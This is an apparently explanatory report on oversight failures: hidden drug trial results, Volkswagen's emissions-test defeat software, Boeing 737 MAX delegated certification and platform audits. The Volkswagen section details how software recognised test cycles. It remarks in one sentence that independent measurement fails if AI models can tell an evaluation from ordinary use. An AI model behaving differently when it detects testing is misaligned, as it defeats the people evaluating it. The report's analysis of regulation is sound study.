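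Companies left some bad trials unpublished and combined others. Of the eight newer trials that journals failed to report accurately, six were never published. The other two, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, were published as a single pooled analysis that used a different method to account for patients who dropped out. Neither trial had succeeded alone, but the pooled result was statistically significant, and the article led with it.

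The improvement is real, but its cause is hard to determine. Turner and colleagues think new rules on trial registration probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants came in the same years. Four drugs are also a small sample. Five of the six missing trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and the journals reported every trial of the two newest drugs accurately. When the team counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared.

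Researchers also sometimes leave trials unpublished without meaning to deceive anyone. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeat in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Nobody published it at the time. Doctors went on prescribing drugs of the same class, which probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. Leaving a disappointing trial unpublished, perhaps in the belief that the deaths were chance, can do as much harm as deliberately hiding it.

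### Tamiflu and the study reports

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of Tamiflu (oseltamivir), Roche's influenza drug, in case of a pandemic, hoping it would prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. Much of the evidence for these benefits came from a 2003 article that pooled ten trials, all funded by Roche. Only two of the ten had been published in full, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

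In 2009, researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, could not check the claim because they lacked the data from the other eight trials. They asked Roche for it, but the company wanted a confidentiality agreement and then did not supply the full reports. In 2012, three of the researchers, Doshi and colleagues, described their failed attempts to get the reports and argued that study reports should be public. By then, Europe's medicines regulator had released part of the material. Roche agreed in 2013 to hand over the rest.

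*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is a review based on the study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. The review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by a little under 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused nausea and vomiting. It found no reliable evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

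Not everyone accepted their method. A later analysis, funded by Roche, separated patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza from the rest. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that this analysis found a benefit of about a day in adults with confirmed influenza and none in patients who turned out to have something else. The two results are compatible. If two-thirds of the patients in a trial have influenza and the drug shortens their illness by 25 hours, the average reduction across all patients is about 17 hours. The average is the relevant figure for a doctor unless a quick test can confirm influenza, in which case the 25 hours applies. The drug's effect on hospital admissions remained in dispute, but a 2023 analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, used the released reports and found no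 clear reduction even in patients with confirmed influenza.

So the reports let researchers with no ties to Roche take part in the argument, though they did not end it. The FDA had never accepted the larger claim, and the American label did not include a claim that Tamiflu prevented serious complications. But another US agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, still recommended the drug, partly because of the published analysis.

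### Registers, new powers and public reports

If a sponsor lists a trial and its primary outcome in a public register before the first patient enrols, outsiders can see if the trial goes unreported or the outcome changes. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose 73% over five months in 2005. Turner and colleagues note that some journals that endorse the policy still publish trials registered late or not at all.

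Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors to post results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The requirement covers most trials that come after the initial small safety tests, involve FDA-regulated products and have a link to the United States. The posted results must include the primary and secondary outcomes and the side effects (Gottfried 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*).

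For Study 329, these tables would have shown that Paxil failed on its planned outcomes. They would not have corrected the harm data, because a complete table is still misleading if it counts suicidal behaviour as changeable mood. That miscounting was visible only in the case report forms. The law came too late for the Tamiflu trials.

The same Act gave the FDA the powers it had lacked over Vioxx. The agency can now order a safety change to a label if negotiations fail, and it can order a company to study a drug that is already on sale. The evidence on how well companies obey is mixed. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of follow-up studies running behind schedule. But RAPS's *Study* reports research from July 2026 that found sponsors had completed the follow-up work for nearly nine in ten drugs approved with such obligations. Both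 findings can be true, since Hilzenrath also counted medical devices and a study may finish years late, while patients keep taking the drug.

Europe has gone furthest in publishing the study reports themselves. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency began releasing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, with personal details and some commercial information blacked out. It suspended the releases in 2018 when Brexit forced it to move from London, restarted them in 2023 for new active substances, and widened them in 2025. Since January 2025 every trial under way in the EU must also be in a public register. The FDA piloted a similar release of study reports in 2018 but did not continue it. It still publishes its own reviews of approved drugs, and in July 2025 it began publishing its rejection letters. According to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make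 trial results public*, it published more than 200 of them. An analyst told BioSpace that companies can no longer easily misrepresent why the FDA turned a drug down.

### A deadline that few sponsors fear

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%, and attributes the difference to a badly written law that makes officials search each trial's files to decide whether it is covered. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* mentions another analysis, which found that as many as 59% of trials missed the deadline, including those that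 reported late.

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed eight formal notices and no fines. Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2022.

The threat is weaker still because the daily fine starts only if a sponsor has not corrected the problem 30 days after a formal notice. A company that would rather keep a bad result quiet can therefore wait for a notice, post the result within 30 days and risk almost nothing. In the filter example, an owner lied because the regulator was unlikely to catch him. Here anyone can see who is late, because the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford University publishes the list in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which it does because the FDA does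 not. Better detection would do little to make sponsors report on time while the chance of a fine stays close to zero.

The FDA blames a shortage of resources. It told the magazine *Undark* that automated email made the most of what it had, whereas formal action requires it to review each case. UAEM, a campaign group that has petitioned for fines, says the notices the FDA does send have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expects the emails alone to bring out hundreds of missing results, as similar reminders have in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the agency should simply start fining people.

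Reminders are likely to work best on universities, where, according to TranspariMED, the usual problem is that researchers gain nothing by writing up a failed trial. Reminders are less likely to persuade a company that has a commercial reason to withhold results. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

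## Volkswagen's diesel software: a product that recognised the test

Drug regulators depend on records that companies hold, but anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust. Volkswagen still sold diesel cars in the United States for about seven years with software that cheated on emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the number at about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs and help form smog.

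A carmaker needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a new model. It runs most of the tests itself and submits the results, and the agency repeats some of them. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforces its own limits, which several other states have adopted. The car is tested on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver matches a speed prescribed for each second while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph.

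The schedule is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every maker faces the same conditions. A dishonest maker therefore knows exactly how the car will be driven during the test. American and European law both ban "defeat devices", features that make a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the test. Both allow narrow exceptions, such as for preventing engine damage.

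### What cheating saved

Diesel engines produce both soot and NOx, and reducing one often increases the other. An engine can feed some exhaust back into its intake, which cuts NOx but makes more soot, so the filter that catches the soot clogs faster. Another method stores NOx in a catalyst, which the engine has to clean every few minutes by burning extra fuel. A third sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, which works well, but its tank needs refilling.

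New York's attorney general alleged in a complaint that Volkswagen's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the company had to make it last 120,000. At that rate a car would need two replacements. At an assumed $1,500 each, replacing the filters in half a million cars would cost Volkswagen $1.5 billion. Weakening the NOx controls on the road made the filter last longer and saved fuel, and buyers had no way to notice the extra NOx.

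### How the software told a test from a drive

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how the cars recognised the test by studying the software in their engine computers. The supplier Bosch made the computers and wrote the code, and each carmaker set the values that adapted the code to its models. In its documents, Bosch called the test detector the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise.

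When the engine started, the software checked that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within wide limits. If they were, it treated the car as being under test. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time it had been moving. For each official test, the software stored the least and greatest distance a car following that test could have covered at each moment. A car on the FTP-75 test covers about 3.5 miles in ten minutes, so a car that has covered 9 miles in that time must be on a real road. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every stored test, the software switched to other settings, which could change how much exhaust the engine recirculated and how it injected fuel.

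The software could safely mistake ordinary driving for a test, because the car would only run cleanly for a few miles and Volkswagen would lose almost nothing. Mistaking a test for ordinary driving could have lost the company its certificate, so the software treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. General Motors had used a cruder test detector in Cadillacs between 1991 and 1995. Laboratories then tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine computer treated a running air conditioner as proof that the car was not being tested.

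Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for detectors like Volkswagen's and found a potential one in 406 of 926 software versions. The program could not find simpler devices, such as one they identified by hand in the Fiat 500X. That car cleaned its NOx catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than Europe's twenty-minute test. Fiat Chrysler denied that its diesels could detect a test.

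The researchers relied partly on Bosch documents that car enthusiasts trade online. They checked the key functions against the code but could not be certain that all the documents were genuine. Regulators could have demanded such documents, but a modern car can have 100 million lines of code. To find the cheat, an official reading the documents in 2012 would have had to suspect that a noise setting controlled pollution.

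### Three cars on the road

The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group. Its staff knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and they hoped to show that cars built for stricter American limits did better. They approached West Virginia University, whose engineers had long measured exhaust from moving trucks. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and the ICCT awarded it about $69,000.

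The engineers put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the results with the American limit of about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. The engineers also had two of the cars tested on the rollers at CARB's laboratory.

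| Car | NOx control | On the road | On the rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Storage catalyst | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under 40% of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The Jetta emitted at least 30 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as on the rollers. The road tests began with warm engines, so the extra pollution that a cold engine usually produces could not explain the difference. None of the cars showed a fault code. The BMW mostly met the limit, which showed that a diesel car could do so outside a laboratory. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, although it met the limit when cruising at a steady speed on flat road.

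Thompson and colleagues labelled the cars A, B and C, did not allege cheating, and warned that three cars could not support conclusions about diesels in general. One of the engineers, Thiruvengadam (2019), later wrote that "serendipity played a major role". Part of the luck was that CARB offered its laboratory, where its staff saw the two cars with high road emissions pass the official test. That made an innocent explanation for the road emissions less likely.

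### From the report to the admission

CARB opened an investigation in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall, saying new software would solve the problem. CARB tested a recalled car in May 2015 and found that it still emitted far too much NOx on the road. Its staff also repeatedly ran the middle part of the official test on the rollers, a pattern that matched none of the schedules stored in the car's software. The car's NOx rose as the test went on.

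Meanwhile somebody had improved the detector. Contag and colleagues found that Passat software dated 3 December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver on test rollers has no reason to turn. Its distance limits fitted up to 17 test schedules, more than any other software they examined, including a new international test that Europe did not adopt until 2017. Matching so many schedules would have made more ordinary drives look like tests, and the steering check helped to exclude them.

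CARB and the EPA told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. Volkswagen admitted to the device in early September 2015, and the EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September. The admission was incomplete. On 2 November the EPA accused the company of using a similar device in its larger, 3.0-litre engines, and on 19 November Volkswagen officials told the agency that this second device had been in all their American cars with those engines since 2009.

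In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of multi-billion-dollar settlements for the cars. By its own count, the scandal has cost it about €33 billion. Volkswagen had little reason to expect losses this large when it installed the software, because General Motors had paid a fine of only $11 million over the Cadillacs and had to recall them. If cheating saved $1.5 billion, an $11 million fine would not have deterred even a company that was certain it would be caught.

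### Why regulators missed it

The EPA did check cars that people had already bought, but it put them back on the rollers and repeated the known test. It already had reason to distrust laboratory results. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the agency, paying $83.4 million in penalties, over engines that ran cleanly in the laboratory and switched to fuel-saving settings on long motorway drives. West Virginia University had developed some of its portable equipment for those cases. Afterwards the agency required truck-engine makers, but not carmakers, to measure emissions on the road. By 2014 the truck-engine makers were sending it results, which appear in EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*.

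That choice of priorities was defensible. According to an ICCT summary of a 2017 study in *Nature*, diesel NOx above the limits caused about 1,100 American deaths in 2015, and trucks and buses caused ten times as much of the harm as cars. But a small on-road programme for cars would have cost little, and the EPA had known since the Cadillac case that a carmaker might cheat in this way.

Europe had better data but did less with it, mainly because it lacked the authority and will to act. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) reported on-road measurements of 15 diesel cars from 97 trips. Nearly all the European data came from members of the European Commission's own working group, which was already drafting an on-road test. But European law at the time set limits only for the laboratory test, so a car that exceeded them on the road was not necessarily illegal. Officials who wanted to act would have had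 to prove that a particular car contained a defeat device.

The American regulators had a data gap, because Volkswagen had not disclosed the device, and a skill gap, because they could not have found it in the code. The West Virginia engineers avoided both gaps by testing the cars on the road instead of reading the software. They could do this because the harm was physical, the cars were on open sale and the law set a numerical limit to compare with their results. This was independent measurement, like the restaurant inspector's laboratory test of a meal she bought herself. Volkswagen could not have cheated on this test by detecting ordinary driving, because the cars had to run cleanly in ordinary driving to pass. The method fails if the firm can recognise the inspector, as Uber tried to do with software for identifying officials, or if AI models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

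Independent measurement alone did not make Volkswagen admit the truth. The company offered other explanations for the engineers' results for over a year, and it confessed when regulators threatened to block a year of its diesel sales, which a university could not have done.

### Road tests and court cases since 2015

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would screen for defeat devices as part of its regular checks. Kirill Levchenko, a researcher on the software study, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore". The EU began requiring on-road tests for new car models in 2017, and at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx.

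Outsiders have also kept testing vehicles. West Virginia University tested five Fiat Chrysler vehicles on the road and in the laboratory (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017). A white paper on the ICCT's website sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious software by testing vehicles, using two Mercedes cars as the example (summarised in ICCT, *VW defeat devices*). But in a report on American real-world data, ICCT (2020) still listed the existence of unidentified defeat devices as an unknown.

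Courts are still deciding who should pay. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The fraud conviction of Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's Audi brand, became final in December 2025, according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*. Volkswagen had agreed in 2021 to drop its claims against him in return for €4.1 million, although investors' lawyers put the damage attributed to him at about €300 million. In 2026 an appeal court in Celle ruled the shareholders' approval of that deal invalid because the company had not told them enough about his wealth. Volkswagen may still challenge the ruling.

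An English case shows that proving a car has a defeat device is much harder than measuring high emissions. About 1.6 million people sued several carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault-Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, and the judge examined 20 sample vehicles. In her judgment of 10 July, Cockerill (2026) wrote that European law, which still governs these cars in Britain, defines a defeat device "less than helpfully". She ruled that the device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Volkswagen's stored schedules would plainly qualify, but software that reduces the controls in cold weather might not, even if the car pollutes heavily on most winter days.

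The High Court's summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), records that both sides agreed the cars did not have to meet the limits outside the official test, so a result like the Jetta's would not have been enough for the claimants to win. Cockerill rejected most of the allegations but found against one strategy in some Mercedes cars and another in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. She added that a wider definition would have produced more findings, including some against each of the lead manufacturers. According to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026), the claimants' lawyers said her reading was much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe and that they might appeal. The court has scheduled a further trial for October 2026 to decide what the carmakers owe for the breaches she found.

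## Boeing 737 MAX: when the regulator delegates to the firm's engineers

Carmakers run most of their own emissions tests, but an official still decides whether a model passes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner built in the United States, lets some of the manufacturer's employees make many of those decisions on its behalf. It delegated most of the work of approving Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings, and software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

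### Why the FAA delegates

Before an airliner can carry passengers, somebody has to check a huge number of drawings, calculations and test results against the rules. The engineers who designed a part often understand it best, and they work for the manufacturer. US law therefore lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's qualified employees to decide whether a design complies, while the manufacturer continues to pay and supervise them.

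The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Since 2009 it has mostly authorised whole companies, which gave it less say over the individuals who do the work. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, counts about 1,500 Boeing employees in the scheme. Hiring that many engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost the FAA $300 million a year for Boeing alone. Delegation saves the FAA less than that because many of these employees also do ordinary work for Boeing.

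The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had at first kept safety documents on MCAS but later delegated them.

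### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines made its nose tend to rise further when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it suddenly loses lift. MCAS countered the rise by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

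Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds and letting it move the stabiliser further. According to widely published figures, the most it could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that the stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would therefore have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5.

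The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots brought it back up. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The computer could have compared the two sensors and switched MCAS off when they disagreed, even though the comparison would not have shown which one was wrong.

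Boeing relied on the pilots instead. FAA guidance gave them about four seconds to respond to this kind of fault. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result, although at least four of Boeing's delegated engineers knew of it and it appeared in six internal documents. Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to share those documents.

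The safety analysis also contained a questionable calculation. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be at most one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range at the time:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The failure itself could thus have a probability as high as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard way to show compliance, because the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, which it considered less critical, it did not redo the analysis. It assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it expected pilots to correct each one before the next.

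### How the FAA came to rely on an old description

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. Southwest Airlines had firm orders for 200 MAXs, and Boeing had promised it a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the delegated engineers agreed with the decision.

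On 30 March 2016, hours after the managers approved the extension, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the extension until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing did not add the low-speed version of MCAS to some of the documents it submitted, and it scattered the description of the system across several others. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA specialists could not have learned from these filings which sensor data MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. It noted that some FAA staff may have been briefed, and the House committee found that the agency's offices communicated badly with one another, so the information gap was partly between offices inside the FAA.

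Some people at Boeing noticed the danger. In December 2015 a delegated engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016 another raised concerns about bad sensor data, and a colleague asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. Other Boeing staff dismissed the concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the extension he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had been so slow to respond. As at AIG, a regulator who had questioned only the executive in charge would have learned little about these problems.

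Boeing's procedures made it harder for doubts to reach the FAA. A delegated engineer with a problem had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's certification unit first. He could contact the agency directly only to understand an approved method of showing compliance, and had to submit a summary of the conversation afterward.

The FAA was also short of staff and expertise. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That left about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. Until the first crash, the FAA's main limitation on MCAS was a lack of data, but these shortages had probably encouraged it to give up reviewing the documents that might have provided that data. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

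### Pressure on the delegated engineers

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. More than 520 replied, and 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation Committee.

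These figures probably do not measure how common pressure was across the whole group, since only about a third replied and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so. They also do not show that anyone approved an unsafe design as a result. But respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for both Boeing and the FAA, and these problems were not limited to a few bad managers. The FAA had also found undue pressure in its own interviews with delegated engineers.

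Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report pressure. Its chief engineer said that Boeing gave managers regular training on the subject and that the FAA had audited its response, but neither answer dealt with employees' fear of reporting pressure.

In a draft survey from February 2020, 54% of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% said that outside influence was affecting safety. The House report describes the agency's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture. Its best evidence is two cases in which the agency had the knowledge it needed, but FAA managers overruled their own specialists. One concerned a rudder cable in the MAX, and the other concerned lightning protection in the Boeing 787.

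### The estimate of 15 more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. The FAA had removed a reference to MCAS from the draft order.

In December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, even with the new instructions, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault. An FAA review board saw the estimate on 11 December. The agency let the MAX keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

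On the agency's assumptions, waiting until July carried only a roughly 2% chance of a crash. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly, there would be one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would together fly about 226 such years in seven months.

But that figure depends on the assumption about pilots, and the evidence for it was poor. Two crews were known to have faced the fault by then, and one of them had crashed. The other had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the day before and recovered only because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them which switches to use. Two flights cannot establish a failure rate, but if half of all crews failed instead of one in 100, the same calculation would give about one crash before July.

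Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, told Congress that the agency did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote that the agency had already decided in November that MCAS needed a redesign. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. In February 2019 he and his colleagues told two committee chairmen that the crash was a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after the second crash.

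In December the FAA still lacked information, because it had not seen the simulator result and did not begin its first detailed review of MCAS until January. But it knew the software was dangerous, had an estimate of the deaths to expect and had the power to ground the aircraft. By then the main obstacle was the FAA's lack of will to act, reinforced by optimism about what pilots could do.

### The case for delegation

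Flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating heavily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports an average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, said in May 2019 that US airlines had made 90 million flights in that ten-year period. The review found that most aviation authorities delegate, and that extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe if the authority supervises it properly. A committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary also supported keeping the FAA's delegation system.

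This record is good evidence against abolishing delegation, but weaker evidence for the form the FAA had adopted by 2016. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and most aircraft flying in that decade had been approved before 2009. The House report notes that the 787 and the MAX were both developed under the newer scheme and that regulators grounded both, the 787 because of battery fires, though it does not attribute all their faults to delegation.

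Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules, and a draft FAA review reached the same conclusion. If they were right, replacing Boeing's engineers with officials who applied the same rules might not have prevented the crashes. The rules did not require Boeing to test how pilots would cope with several alarms at once.

The MAX case suggests some conditions under which delegation fails. The FAA decided what to delegate partly from Boeing's own descriptions, so when Boeing presented a system as a small addition, the FAA saw little reason to review it itself. Boeing engineers doing the delegated work often had no duty to report doubts to the FAA and could expect trouble if they did. The agency also had too few experienced people to repeat the most important checks. Supervisors of banks' own risk models faced some of the same problems, and outside evaluators working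 inside AI companies could face them too.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Companies can face fines for interfering with engineers who do this delegated work.

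The FAA had allowed the MAX to fly again a month earlier. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, and Boeing had no record of this. The FAA had itself issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since late 2019, so delegation was not the main cause. The agency's inspectors were no more able than Boeing's to notice missing bolts behind a cabin wall when the paperwork didn't show that anyone had touched them. More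 frequent checks on the factory floor would have been more likely to catch the problem.

The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. In 2025 it began to relax its controls, renewing Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June. In late September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. In September it also proposed fines of $3.1 million against the company. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to sign off a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards.

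## Large technology platforms: audits, whistleblowers and data access

Social networks, online marketplaces and ride-hailing apps show each customer something different and can change it overnight. Officials who examine one person's Facebook feed therefore learn mostly about that feed, whereas engineers who examined one Boeing 737 MAX learned about the others because every aircraft left the factory with much the same software. The full record of what a platform showed all its customers is on the company's own servers.

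### Why a feed is hard to inspect

A social network has more posts than anyone will read, so software ranks them. In simplified form, the software estimates how likely a user is to respond to a post in each possible way, multiplies each likelihood by the points assigned to that response, and adds up the results. Internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 show that Facebook had assigned one point to a like and 30 to a substantial comment.

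Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like and 30 for a long comment. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a long comment scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a long comment scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, so the user sees the insult first. The user can't tell whether the insult came first because of the point values, the estimated probabilities or something a friend did. Another user may see the two posts in the opposite order.

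The company can also run experiments. If it shows one ranking to a million randomly chosen people and another to a different million, any large difference in their behaviour comes from the ranking. For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 people, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether this changed the mood of their own posts. The effect was tiny, and outsiders learned of the experiment when the researchers published it in 2014. A regulator without access to such experiments can compare heavy users with light ones, but it may not be able to tell whether the platform makes people unhappy or unhappy people spend more time on it.

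### An audit based on the company's own assertions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. A user could limit posts to friends, but if a friend installed an app, Facebook by default also passed the user's data to the app's developer. Facebook settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required it for 20 years to run a privacy programme and not to misrepresent how it shared data. In its *Statement of the Commission* (2012), the FTC promised that Facebook would "submit to privacy audits" and face penalties of up to $16,000 for each violation.

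An independent professional approved by the FTC would assess the programme after six months and then every two years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and how they met the order, and certify that they worked. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but it kept the later ones and handed them over on request. For five years, it also had to keep any document that called its compliance into question, but the FTC had to ask for those too.

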